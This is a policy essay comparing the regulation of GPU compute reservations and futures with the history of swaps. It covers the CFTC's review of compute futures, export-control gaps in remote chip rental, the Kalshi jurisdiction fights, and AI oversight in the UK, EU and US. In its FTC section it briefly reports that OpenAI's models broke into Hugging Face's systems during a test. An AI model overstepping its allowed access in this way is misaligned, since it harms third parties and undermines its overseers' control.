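The reservation and the cash contract give the company the same protection against price changes, but the law treats them very differently. Born made much the same comparison between swaps and futures in 1998. Only the reservation guarantees that the company will have chips, though, and the money guaranteed by the cash contract may be of little use in a shortage.

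A swap can easily be written to look like a reservation. For example, a reservation could let the provider pay the difference between the index and $5 instead of supplying any GPUs. If the parties expect to use that clause, the contract is a swap. But a regulator would have to know the contract existed before it could ask what they expected.

One reason for speculators not to disguise bets as reservations is that GPU hours, unlike oil, cannot be stored. A trader who reserves too many has to find a user immediately or lose the money, so an index contract is usually cheaper for pure speculation.

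### What has been listed

Several companies now publish the indexes that a cash contract needs. Silicon Data, a start-up, had indexes for Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and added one for the newer B200 in December 2025. In April 2026 it published a forward curve, which shows expected prices for later months. Kutler (2026), in *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?*, describes a rush of products based on these and rival indexes.

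| Venue | Product | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CME, through its NYMEX exchange | Futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes | Under CFTC review |
| Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) | Futures on indexes from the start-ups Ornn and NATIVX | Announced in May and July 2026 |
| Architect | Futures and options, in partnership with Ornn | Announced |
| Kalshi | Contracts on GPU prices | Trading |
| Polymarket | Bets on the average H200 rent in December 2026 | Trading |

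CME's plans are the most detailed. Each contract would cover 730 GPU-hours, or about one chip for one month, according to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). Traders could take positions up to three years ahead, and the contracts would settle in cash. The company in the example would need 12,000 contracts to cover its year.

US exchanges can usually list a new contract by certifying to the CFTC that it complies with the law. CME planned to start trading compute futures on 5 October 2026, but in August the CFTC asked the public to comment on compute derivatives. The request proposed no new rules (Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down*). It drew more than 100 responses (Srinivasan (2026), in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). The agency extended its review in September. In November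 CME agreed to wait another 60 days, on condition that no other regulated exchange listed a similar contract in the meantime. Trading is now unlikely before early 2027, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times and The Information.

Trading is therefore small. CME's futures have no volume, and as of November there was no public market in standardised long-dated compute futures. Traders on Polymarket, which like Kalshi is a prediction market, put the chance of an average H200 rent above $5 an hour in December at 99%, according to prices relayed by Macro Markets, but such odds can reflect very little money being bet. The brokerage BGC set up a division in June to arrange private deals. All of this is probably tiny compared with private reservations, which account for most of the economic value, in the CFTC's preliminary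 view.

CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned why CME's compute futures contract faced a long review when Kalshi already offered something similar (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*). Then, in September, the Trump administration ordered Kalshi to scrap an AI price tracker over national security concerns (Albergotti and Hoffman, 2026, *Trump administration orders Kalshi to scrap AI price tracker*).

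### How a few rentals could move an index

The CFTC worries mainly that someone could manipulate the indexes of GPU rental prices. Exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. The indexes have to draw on a market where companies negotiate most prices in private, and some also use list prices, which the providers set themselves.

A trader could profit by overpaying for computing power to raise the price index that determines the value of their futures. Suppose the index is the average hourly price of 2.5 million GPU-hours rented on public platforms in a month, normally $5. A trader holds 20,000 futures contracts, which cover 14.6 million GPU-hours and gain value if the index rises. The trader rents 500,000 of the 2.5 million hours at $6 each, which costs an extra $500,000 and raises the average to $5.20. The futures gain 20 cents for each hour they cover,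 or $2.92 million in total.

If the trader rents from a company it secretly controls, it doesn't lose even the $500,000. 金融界 reports that Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, warned of this kind of trade between related companies. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the start-up Compute Desk, told the CFTC that indexes based on short-term rentals were very likely to be manipulated, because those markets are small and cheap to move.

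Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, disagrees. He says Silicon Data's indexes are robust and use prices from many smaller cloud companies, not just a few giants. He may be right, but he has a financial interest. DRW has invested in Silicon Data and plans to trade the contracts. Wilson also co-founded Compute Exchange, a marketplace that supplies some of the index's data and has the same chief executive as Silicon Data. CME's venture arm is an investor too.

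Index providers can reduce the problem by discarding outliers, and exchanges can reduce it by limiting the size of positions. Kalshi wants separate contracts for the H100, H200 and B200 (Bulusu (2026), in *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units*), which would match a buyer's costs more closely. But each index would then be based on fewer rentals, making it easier to move.

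The CFTC also asked whether it should allow a derivative whose settlement price depends on data that the agency may be unable to observe or verify. With swaps, the equivalent question came after the market had reached tens of trillions of dollars. This time the agency asked before the main contracts started trading, and it has held them back. However, its review does not cover the reservations, and it may struggle to police whatever it approves. According to Chambers' *Derivatives 2026* (2026), the CFTC has one commissioner out of an intended five and began the year with over 20% fewer staff.

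### Renting a chip that needs an export licence

A reservation of computing power counts as a forward under derivatives law because the customer takes delivery of the computing power, but export law does not treat this as a delivery.

The Commerce Department's export regulations control "items", meaning goods, software and technology. Since October 2022, a company has needed a licence to ship Nvidia's H100 to China. Since 2023, it has also needed one to ship such chips to a data centre elsewhere if the owner has its headquarters in China. But if a Malaysian company owns the data centre and rents H100s over the internet to a customer in Shanghai, the chips stay in Malaysia and only data and results cross the border. The department advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity in this way was not an export of the computer.

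The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought. China could not have imported those chips without a licence.

US agencies have known about the gap for years and have tried to narrow it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Two years later it had not finished the rule. In January 2025 it issued a broad regulation on the spread of AI chips and models worldwide, but in May, under President Trump, the department announced that it would withdraw the regulation. Under guidance it published at the same time, a company may need a licence if it knows that a customer based in China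 will use the chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

A rule that depends on what a cloud company knows is hard to enforce against one that asks its customers few questions. The rule also doesn't cover ordinary commercial training, even though a model trained for business may later have military uses.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled chips, much as it does for shipments. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. If it became law, the department would still have to decide which customers and chips to cover, because the bill does not itself ban remote access. Under the rules in early 2026, renting advanced chips to a Chinese company abroad was generally lawful unless the provider knew of a forbidden use or sanctions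 barred the customer.

Physical delivery under a futures contract could make access to chips harder to supervise, because an exchange matches buyers and sellers who never meet. Cash settlement avoids this problem because the buyer never gets access to a chip. The CFTC expects most compute derivatives to settle in cash at first, but it has asked whether money laundering and customer identity are bigger concerns in compute than in more mature commodity markets.

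### The case for leaving these contracts alone

Changes in the price of computing power hurt companies that cannot plan for them. Fortune reported that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 and blamed it mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A reservation or a futures contract would have fixed the price earlier. Cloud companies have the opposite problem, because they borrow to buy GPUs and a fall in GPU rental prices can leave them unable to repay. Lenders should charge less interest when they know a cloud company's income is safe, and a rate two percentage points lower saves $20 million a year on a $1 billion loan.

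The parties are also mostly large companies with good lawyers. Regulating every reservation as a derivative would burden thousands of ordinary purchases, which is why Congress excluded forwards. Business could also move elsewhere. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which led a funding round for Ornn, told the CFTC that without an American futures market, trading might shift to scattered platforms or offshore. Kutler notes that Shanghai's government has already listed compute futures among its ambitions.

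The hedging argument is convincing, but it mostly supports allowing futures, which come with margin and reporting requirements. It is a much weaker argument for leaving private contracts unreported. The argument that the parties are sophisticated has the same weakness as it did for swaps, because it doesn't cover people who never signed the contracts. If a developer stops paying for the computing power it reserved, the losses may fall on whoever lent money to build the data centre.

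Those losses would be far smaller than the headline commitments. A provider whose customer fails can rent the chips to somebody else, so it loses only the difference in price and the cost of any idle time. If rents had fallen from $5 to $4, the price difference would be a fifth of the remaining contract. But AI developers are most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak, which is also when rents would be lowest and new customers hardest to find. Futures would not prevent this. Carmen Li, who runs Silicon Data, says herself that they cannot fix weak demand or badly allocated capital.

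Remote access can also be defended on the grounds that a provider can monitor how customers use rented chips and cut off their access, which nobody can do with chips already shipped to China. This defence works only if the provider is willing to monitor them and somebody can make it act.

### What data would show risk building

No law requires companies to report physical purchases of computing, as the compliance executive Ty Greenberg, quoted by Kutler, points out. The CFTC had to ask the public for basic information such as how much computing is traded under each type of contract, how many companies trade it, and what share of published prices they pay. Securities filings help a little, but they cover only some companies. Adding up the totals in these filings would also count chips more than once if one company reserves them and rents them to another.

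The most useful figures would be how much each large buyer owes each provider and how much the provider has borrowed against that amount. Ten cloud companies might each look financially sound while relying on the same two customers, just as each of LTCM's banks knew only its own exposure to the fund. Regulators could then compare contract prices with current rents. A buyer paying $5 for computing power that now rents for $3 has a strong reason to renegotiate or abandon the contract.

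Resales would show whether reservations were turning into a financial market. If buyers used 95% of the hours they reserved, the forward exclusion would be working as intended, but if most hours were resold several times before anyone ran a program on them, or ended in a cash payment, it would be exempting something closer to futures trading. For index contracts, the warning sign is a high ratio of hours in open positions to hours in the rentals used to calculate the index. That ratio was almost six to one in the manipulation example.

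To enforce export controls, regulators need to know how many advanced chips each foreign customer rents across all providers. A customer could rent 500 chips from each of twenty companies without seeming unusual to any of them. The customer checks that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have helped, but they applied to American cloud companies and their foreign resellers, so they might not have covered a Malaysian company with its own data centre.

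## How disputes over jurisdiction leave products unsupervised

Some products are badly supervised because authorities disagree about who is in charge. Even without such a dispute, a contract to rent chips can fall outside the oversight of both the CFTC and the Commerce Department.

A dispute over jurisdiction can end with nobody supervising the product. In 1998, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC questioned the CFTC's authority over swaps, and Congress then removed most of that authority without giving it to anyone else. Two bodies may also apply different rules to the same product, as the CFTC and some US states now do with contracts on sporting events. A dispute can also keep a product off the market even if neither agency has found it harmful, as happened in 1989 to an investment called the index participation.

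### The accord of 1982

When Congress created the CFTC in 1974, it thought that securities markets and futures markets served different purposes and needed separate regulators. As Born explained in 1998, the SEC would oversee capital formation and investment, and the CFTC would oversee speculation and the shifting of risk.

Options did not fit this division. An option on a share gives its holder the right to buy or sell that share at a fixed price. Its value depends on a security, which suggests that the SEC should regulate it, but it only moves risk between two investors and raises no money for the company, which suggests that the CFTC should. In 1980 both agencies claimed jurisdiction over options on certificates backed by pools of mortgages. The SEC allowed stock exchanges to trade them, and the futures exchanges sued.

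While the case was pending, SEC chairman John Shad and CFTC chairman Phillip Johnson agreed that the SEC would regulate options on securities and the CFTC would regulate options on futures. The court then ruled that agencies could not redistribute their powers by agreement, according to the Seventh Circuit's *Chicago Mercantile Exchange v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1989). Congress solved that problem in 1982 by enacting the agreement, known as the Shad-Johnson accord, almost word for word.

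The chairmen had not settled who should regulate futures on a single company's shares, so the accord banned these contracts, along with futures on small groups of shares. The ban began as a temporary measure but lasted until 2000. During that time, an investor could still take on almost the same risk by buying one option on the share and selling another.

Futures on broader share indexes were legal, but both agencies had to approve them. Quimbee's *Board of Trade of City of Chicago v. Securities and Exchange Commission* summarises a 1999 dispute over futures on two Dow Jones averages, one of 20 transport companies and one of 15 utilities. A single company made up more than 12% of the utilities average. The SEC refused to approve the futures, and the exchange had to go to court to overturn the refusal.

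In 2000 Congress lifted the ban on single-stock futures and put them under both the SEC and the CFTC. Trading began in 2002, but the last US exchange that specialised in these contracts closed in 2020. Jones Day's *SEC rebuked for failing to explain why it declined to regulate* (2023) blames their disappearance partly on the burden of joint regulation. That burden seems to be only part of the explanation, since investors could also use options and swaps for much the same purpose.

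### The product that was both

The accord covered options but not other products that resembled both securities and futures. In February 1988 the Philadelphia Stock Exchange asked the SEC for permission to trade one such product, the index participation.

Suppose a share index stands at 300. The buyer of an index participation pays the seller $300 now and can collect the value of the index on a later "cash-out day". If the index has risen to 330, the buyer receives $330, a gain of $30. The buyer of an index future at 300 would also gain $30, but puts up only margin at the start. Unlike a future, an index participation could last indefinitely, and every quarter the seller had to pay the buyer the equivalent of the dividends on the shares in the index.

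The SEC looked at the product mainly from the buyer's side and called it stock, because it paid dividends, investors could sell it or borrow against it, and it lacked only a shareholder's vote. The CFTC looked at the seller, who had promised to pay the value of an index on a set date, as the seller of an index future does. The SEC approved the product in April 1989, and three stock exchanges began trading it in May.

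In August the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the approval aside. It found that the index participation was "no less a future than it is a security, and no more". Under the Commodity Exchange Act, the CFTC had exclusive jurisdiction over any product that was both a future and a security, unless it was an option on a security. The stock exchanges therefore could not list the product, and the futures exchanges could have listed it but had not proposed to.

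At the hearing, the judges asked the SEC's lawyer whether the CFTC could have approved index participations in 1987, before any stock exchange had applied. He said it could have, but that by 1989 it was too late because the SEC had claimed them. The court found no support in either agency's law for a first-come, first-served rule. It also considered a hypothetical version of the product based on wheat prices. This would not be a future on the SEC's reading, and it would obviously not be stock, so neither agency could allow an exchange to trade it.

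The SEC warned that investors would lose a useful product if its rivals won. The court replied that if the product was useful, some futures exchange would offer it. The idea returned in another form in January 1993, when the American Stock Exchange launched SPDR, a fund that held the actual shares in an index and sold its own shares to the public. It gave buyers similar exposure and was clearly a security. The jurisdictional dispute therefore delayed the product by a few years and forced a redesign, which is much less serious than what followed from leaving swaps without a regulator.

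The plaintiffs in 1989 were futures exchanges that wanted to keep out competitors, and similar disputes have followed. The SEC exempted futures on a volatility index called SPIKES from the rules for security futures, but an exchange that listed a rival product challenged the exemption, and a court overturned it in 2023. In June 2026 CME sued the CFTC for approving a Bitcoin contract on Kalshi, a prediction market, as a future. According to Chambers, CME argues that the contract is a swap and that the CFTC relabelled it to avoid the stricter swap rules. A company may care a great deal about a product's legal category because it affects who else can sell it.

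### When the only regulator does little

Giving one agency exclusive jurisdiction prevents conflicting orders, but it also keeps the other agency from acting. In 2015 the CFTC approved a CME future based on the dividends of large US companies, although SEC staff had objected that it might be a security future (Morgan Lewis, 2015). Skadden (2015) argued that the SEC then lost any right to sue over the contract, because courts had held that other agencies lack standing where the CFTC has exclusive jurisdiction.

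When a product has only one regulator, its supervision depends on that regulator. The CFTC brought 13 enforcement actions in the 2025 fiscal year and recovered less than $10 million, compared with 58 actions and $17.1 billion the year before. The case against the collapsed crypto exchange FTX accounted for most of the earlier sum, so the fairer comparison is the number of actions, which fell by more than three-quarters.

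### Event contracts: one product, two sets of rules

Kalshi holds a CFTC licence as an exchange, and in early 2025 it began offering event contracts on sport. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if a team wins. A customer who buys 100 contracts pays $60 and gets $100 if the team wins. A bookmaker might offer odds with the same return. The main differences are that on Kalshi the other side of the bet is usually another trader, and that the customer can sell the contracts before the game ends.

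States license bookmakers, and many bar anyone under 21 from betting on sport. Kalshi argues that only the CFTC may regulate its contracts, because they are swaps on a federally licensed exchange. The CFTC agrees. VitalLaw's *CFTC* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency issued an interim rule that excludes traditional gambling products, such as sportsbook wagers, from the definition of a swap, and proposed to classify event contracts as swaps.

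Federal appeals courts have divided.

| Court | State | Can the state apply its gambling law? |
|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit | New Jersey | No |
| Ninth Circuit, August 2026 | Nevada | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit, September 2026 | Ohio and Tennessee | Yes |
| Fourth Circuit, November 2026 | Maryland | Yes |

The Nevada ruling treated trading in the contracts as gambling, according to CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win* (2026). In *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026), the Sixth Circuit sided with the states because Kalshi had not shown that its sports contracts met the statutory definition of a swap, and because federal law did not override Ohio's or Tennessee's gambling laws even if the contracts were swaps. The second reason matters more for other products because it means a federal agency and a state may both regulate the same contract.

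The Maryland court split two to one. The majority judges agreed on the result for different reasons, and the dissenting judge thought the contracts were swaps that only the CFTC could regulate (Raymond, 2026, *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*). The Sixth Circuit and Maryland rulings concerned preliminary injunctions, so the cases could still go to trial.

For now, the same contract is shielded from state law in New Jersey but subject to it elsewhere. Two associations of gaming regulators complained about this to the Supreme Court, in a filing described in *Gaming Regulator Groups Urge the Supreme Court* (Tupikova, 2026). Utah has gone furthest. In late October the CFTC sued to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, and a day later Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies, according to *262. Sports Bets,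 Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (Vladeck, 2026). When a federal regulator approves a product and a state prosecutes the company for selling it, the company can hardly comply with both except by leaving the state.

New Jersey asked the Supreme Court on 2 September to settle the jurisdiction dispute over Kalshi (NPR, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*, 2026). Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia supported the request (Tupikova, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, 2026). The Court has not yet decided whether to hear the case. Sports contracts brought in about 95% of Kalshi's revenue in 2025, according to a figure cited in CoinLab's *Kalshi asks Supreme Court to deny New Jersey's petition* (2026), so most of its business depends on the outcome.

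Federal law lets the CFTC block contracts that involve war, terrorism, assassination or gaming if they are against the public interest. In June the agency proposed a definition of "gaming" and a procedure for making these decisions, and on 4 December it approved the final version (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). The rule does not ban sports contracts outright. It also cannot settle the dispute with the states, because an agency's rule on public interest does not decide whether Congress overrode state law.

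### Who can act on one AI agent in the UK

In the UK, a greater risk than regulators fighting over AI agents is that each leaves a problem to the others. This could happen with an agent that can read email, search the web, book travel and invest. The regulators are not in dispute over AI agents, and the four most concerned have published a joint statement on how existing law applies to such products.

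| What the agent does | UK regulator | Area of law |
|---|---|---|
| Buys an unsuitable fund | Financial Conduct Authority | Financial services |
| Recommends a hotel without revealing a commission | Competition and Markets Authority | Consumer protection |
| Stores private emails from the user's friends | Information Commissioner | Data protection |
| Shows the user illegal material from a web search | Ofcom | Online safety |

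Since April 2025 the competition authority has been able to decide for itself that a company broke consumer law and fine it up to 10% of global turnover. Ofcom has said that a chatbot that searches several websites can count as a search service and so have duties under the Online Safety Act.

Only the financial regulator, the FCA, runs a licensing system that might stop this agent before launch, and only if the agent does something that needs a licence. The other regulators mostly act after launch, and none is responsible for judging the agent as a whole. If the agent combines a health detail from an email with a bank balance and then steers the user towards an expensive loan, the data regulator might see a privacy problem, the competition authority a misleading sales practice, and the FCA unlicensed credit broking. Each could reasonably think another should lead. A company could also brief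 one regulator and neglect the rest, and the four regulators made a similar complaint in November.

### The AI Office and national authorities

In the EU, national authorities supervise most AI systems, but the AI Act also gave the AI Office powers over a system if the same company built both the system and the model it runs on.

The Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, moves more of this work to the Office. The Commission's original proposal would have made the Office the only supervisor of systems whose provider also built the model, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. During negotiations, national governments tried to keep their own supervision in areas such as policing, border control and finance.

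Two similar agents can therefore have different supervisors. The AI Office would normally supervise an agent that a large developer builds on its own model, while a national authority would supervise a small company's agent built on the same model through an API. This arrangement spares the largest developers from dealing with 27 countries and lets the people who test a model also examine the product made from it. But a national authority that finds a fault in the small company's agent may have to ask the Office whether the fault lies in the model. A clear division of powers also does little good where the national authority does not exist yet, and some countries missed the Act's August 2025 deadline for naming theirs.

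### The American choice between old powers and a new regulator

Congress has not given any federal agency general authority over AI. The FTC has come closest to acting as a general AI regulator, using its power against unfair or deceptive practices. It began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Its subpoenas sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

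Consumer law is an awkward basis for supervising AI safety. A practice is legally unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, the clearest victim was another technology company. Deception is easier to prove if a developer has advertised safeguards it did not have, but that gives developers a reason to promise less. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first violation.

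Three proposals in Congress would create a dedicated regulator in the Commerce Department. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
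| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability when a model's unintended actions harm others |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Maloy is its only Republican backer. The three sponsors had published an outline on 19 November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

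Of the proposals, the MONITOR Act would most clearly establish who is in charge, because a company could not release an advanced model until one named agency had approved it. Hashim and colleagues consider this a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. A law would at least define the agency's powers and give companies a decision they could challenge. All the proposals would leave the FTC's and the SEC's existing roles in place, so a developer with an approved model might still need a licence to sell investment advice based on it.

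None of the three bills has become law. They will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

### Overriding state AI laws

There is no federal AI law, so California, New York and other states have written their own, and since 2025 some politicians have tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

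In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same executive order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order works only if judges agree with the challenges or states back down.

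In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports and others in urging the Senate to set a federal minimum and let states go further. By then House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). None of the three proposals now pending, including Trahan's own revised bill, would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

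The override that Congress passed in 2000 covered much less than the one the House wanted in 2025. The gambling and bucket-shop laws it displaced threatened to void swaps, but did not require anyone to report positions or hold capital. The 2025 moratorium would have reached laws that require companies to assess and report risks, such as California's SB 53. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 about three months after the Senate vote, and it is now among the few American laws under which an official routinely receives any information about AI models used only inside a company. A moratorium would probably have made it unenforceable from the start.

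Neither federal override put a federal supervisor in place of the states. That was damaging in 2000 because state regulators lost any chance to treat credit default swaps as gambling, and the CFTC lost its authority over them too. An override paired with a capable federal regulator would not leave the same gap. Companies fairly complain about having to meet dozens of different state laws, although New York eased the problem by rewriting its law to resemble California's.

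The litigation over Kalshi also suggests that Congress should say explicitly whether it is overriding state law. In 2000 it named the kinds of state law it was overriding. It was less explicit about sports contracts on federal exchanges, and companies and states have spent almost two years in court over what it meant. One of the Maryland judges wrote that Congress knows how to displace traditional state police powers when it chooses to.

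### Is overlap useful?

The CFTC made the best-known case for overlapping jurisdiction in the 1980s, when the SEC was asking Congress to merge the two agencies' work on financial products. The CFTC argued that having several regulators leads to more competition and experimentation, because a new product can reach the market if any one of them approves it. That would help innovators, but it could also encourage them to look for the most lenient agency, as AIG did when it chose its supervisor.

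When a product's risks are hard to see, the more important benefit of having more than one regulator is that one may notice what another misses. In 1998 only the CFTC wanted to examine whether the swaps market needed new rules. If the Treasury or the Federal Reserve had been the sole regulator, there might have been no public inquiry. Similarly, in March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, when most of its European counterparts had not. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and brought it back about four weeks later with an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Users elsewhere in Europe gained some of the same protections.

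Overlapping oversight can still miss a risk, as it did with the hedge fund LTCM. Several agencies had partial information about the fund, and all of them missed the danger. In such cases, each agency can assume that another has the rest of the information. More agencies would not have helped unless one of them had been responsible for combining what they all knew.

How agencies' powers overlap matters more than how many agencies there are. If every agency must approve a product, the most reluctant one can block it, as happened to some index futures. If one agency has exclusive jurisdiction, the others cannot step in when it fails to act. If each can act under its own law, the others can still act against a company when one does not. This last arrangement creates the most duplicated work for companies and risks contradictory orders, but it is the least likely to leave a product unsupervised.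 The UK has roughly this arrangement for AI agents, and the pending US proposals would create one between the federal government and the states.

Overlapping jurisdiction among federal agencies may now be a weaker check on their mistakes than it was. In 1989 the SEC defended its approval of index participations in court while the CFTC argued against it. Chambers explains that under a 2025 executive order, no executive branch employee may advance a reading of the law that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. The Supreme Court has since ruled that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will. Two agencies that must follow the same legal opinion are unlikely to correct each other. States do not have to follow that opinion, and in the dispute over event contracts it was states that challenged the CFTC.

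## How industry lobbying creates and protects exemptions

Companies usually influence where regulatory boundaries are drawn, because they notice them first and gain most from moving them. Swap dealers lobbied for about 15 years before Congress passed their exclusion in 2000. They supplied definitions, offered to regulate themselves, warned that business would move elsewhere, and welcomed delays for further study. The resulting exclusion was hard to reverse. AI companies have tried much the same tactics, though they need something different from the law.

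### Supplying the definitions

Swap dealers founded their trade association, ISDA, in 1985. In 1987 it published a standard contract called the master agreement. Two firms sign it once, and each later swap between them needs only a short note of the price and dates. The law professor Frank Partnoy, whose work Lockwood discusses, argues that ISDA designed the agreement to evade federal regulation and state common law.

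Lincoln reports that dealers also advised bond issuers who bought credit default swaps to call them "swaps" and never "insurance". If the contracts had counted as insurance, state law would have required sellers to hold reserves and banned customers from buying insurance on someone else's risk.

The CFTC's 1993 exemption did not cover swaps with standardised terms, and Lincoln attributes much of the growing standardisation to ISDA's master agreement. The agreement made swaps easier to trade, which also made them look more like futures, so ISDA's members needed stronger legal protection.

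In a 2022 paper sent to EU officials about the draft AI Act, OpenAI argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although customers might use it in high-risk ways. The final Act makes a similar distinction between systems and models. OpenAI was not the only company to argue for this distinction, and it has merit. Wang and colleagues, who do not sell models, also prefer to regulate uses.

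### Offering self-regulation

In January 1992 Gerald Corrigan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told bankers that he could not see why so many borrowers would want to swap fixed interest rates for floating ones. "I hope this sounds like a warning, because it is," he said. Some commentators wanted to move every swap onto a regulated exchange. David Mullins, the Federal Reserve's vice-chair and later a partner in the hedge fund LTCM, told dealers to set up a self-regulatory body "with teeth" or face whatever rules Washington produced.

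The industry replied in 1993 with a report from the Group of Thirty, a body of senior bankers and officials. The market participants who wrote it recommended that dealers value their positions at market prices, test them against extreme conditions and keep risk managers independent of traders. They opposed any further public regulation, which they thought might discourage new products, and wanted governments to focus on removing legal uncertainty and giving guidance on accounting.

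The report calmed many readers. By 1994 Corrigan had moved to Goldman Sachs, and he told a House subcommittee that he was "hard pressed to think of sensible things" that legislation could do. The GAO was less impressed because it found that no comprehensive public or private rules ensured that dealers managed their risks well, but it still left the main responsibility with company boards. A group of regulators and dealers published a voluntary framework the following year.

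Mary Schapiro, then an SEC commissioner, pointed out this weakness in 1993, saying that a firm can look after its own business but has no responsibility to look at the "big picture". LTCM's lenders were an example of this in 1998.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy made a similar offer on behalf of AI developers, proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models underlying many AI products. Two of Europe's leading developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied for lighter rules. The European Parliament resisted, and the final Act imposed binding duties on providers, with the code of practice as one way to show compliance.

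### Warning that business will leave

Early in 1998 Summers, Rubin's deputy, telephoned Born about her plan to ask for public comments. He reportedly told her, "I have 13 bankers in my office," and said they predicted the worst financial crisis since the Second World War if she went ahead. Officials already had the example of Japan, which had briefly banned derivatives. Regulators cited the money that left the country as a reason not to do the same.

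Sarah Rosen, the White House adviser, wrote in an email that by the Treasury's argument "we could never discuss possible regulation of any market". Project On Government Oversight found the email in the Clinton library's files.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. The threat was less credible than the one swap dealers had made. A dealer could move a swap to London and keep the same American customer, but a company can escape the AI Act only by giving up its European sales.

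### Asking for time

A study does little harm to an industry whose market can keep growing in the meantime. Born had left office by the time the President's Working Group finished the study that the 1998 moratorium had allowed time for.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. The European Commission refused at first, then proposed a shorter delay in November. The amending law of July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, depending on the systems' use. The companies got much of what they wanted, although the duties on general-purpose models stayed in force. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late, which contributed to the delay.

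Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign for limits on lobbying, calculated that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023. The total covers every digital issue, and companies do not have to say how much they spent on the AI Act.

### Making the result hard to undo

One obstacle to regulating swaps again was the statute, which the CFTC could not revise. Another was that officials who had defended the exemption had their own record to protect. In 1999 Douglas Elmendorf, a White House economist, advised colleagues drafting the official report on LTCM to say that financial innovation had made the existing rules inadequate. He was not sure how much this explained, but called it a convenient argument because "it absolves us of regulating badly in the past". Bill Clinton and Alan Greenspan admitted to mistakes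 over derivatives only after the 2008 crisis had begun.

A federal law overriding state AI rules could be equally durable. States could not restore their rules until Congress repealed the law or a court struck it down, even if Congress had not replaced them.

### Why did Congress exclude swaps?

Partnoy treats industry pressure as the main explanation, and some of the best evidence for it comes from officials. Rubin later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had not opposed regulating derivatives, but that the industry's "very strongly held views" against it were "insurmountable". Born thought some of her opponents believed in free markets on principle, while others wanted to please the big banks.

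Rubin's explanation is convenient for him, since he had asked Congress to restrain the CFTC in 1998. He had spent most of his career at Goldman Sachs, and he earned more than $115 million at Citigroup after leaving the Treasury. These close ties to the industry don't show that he made policy in return for a job.

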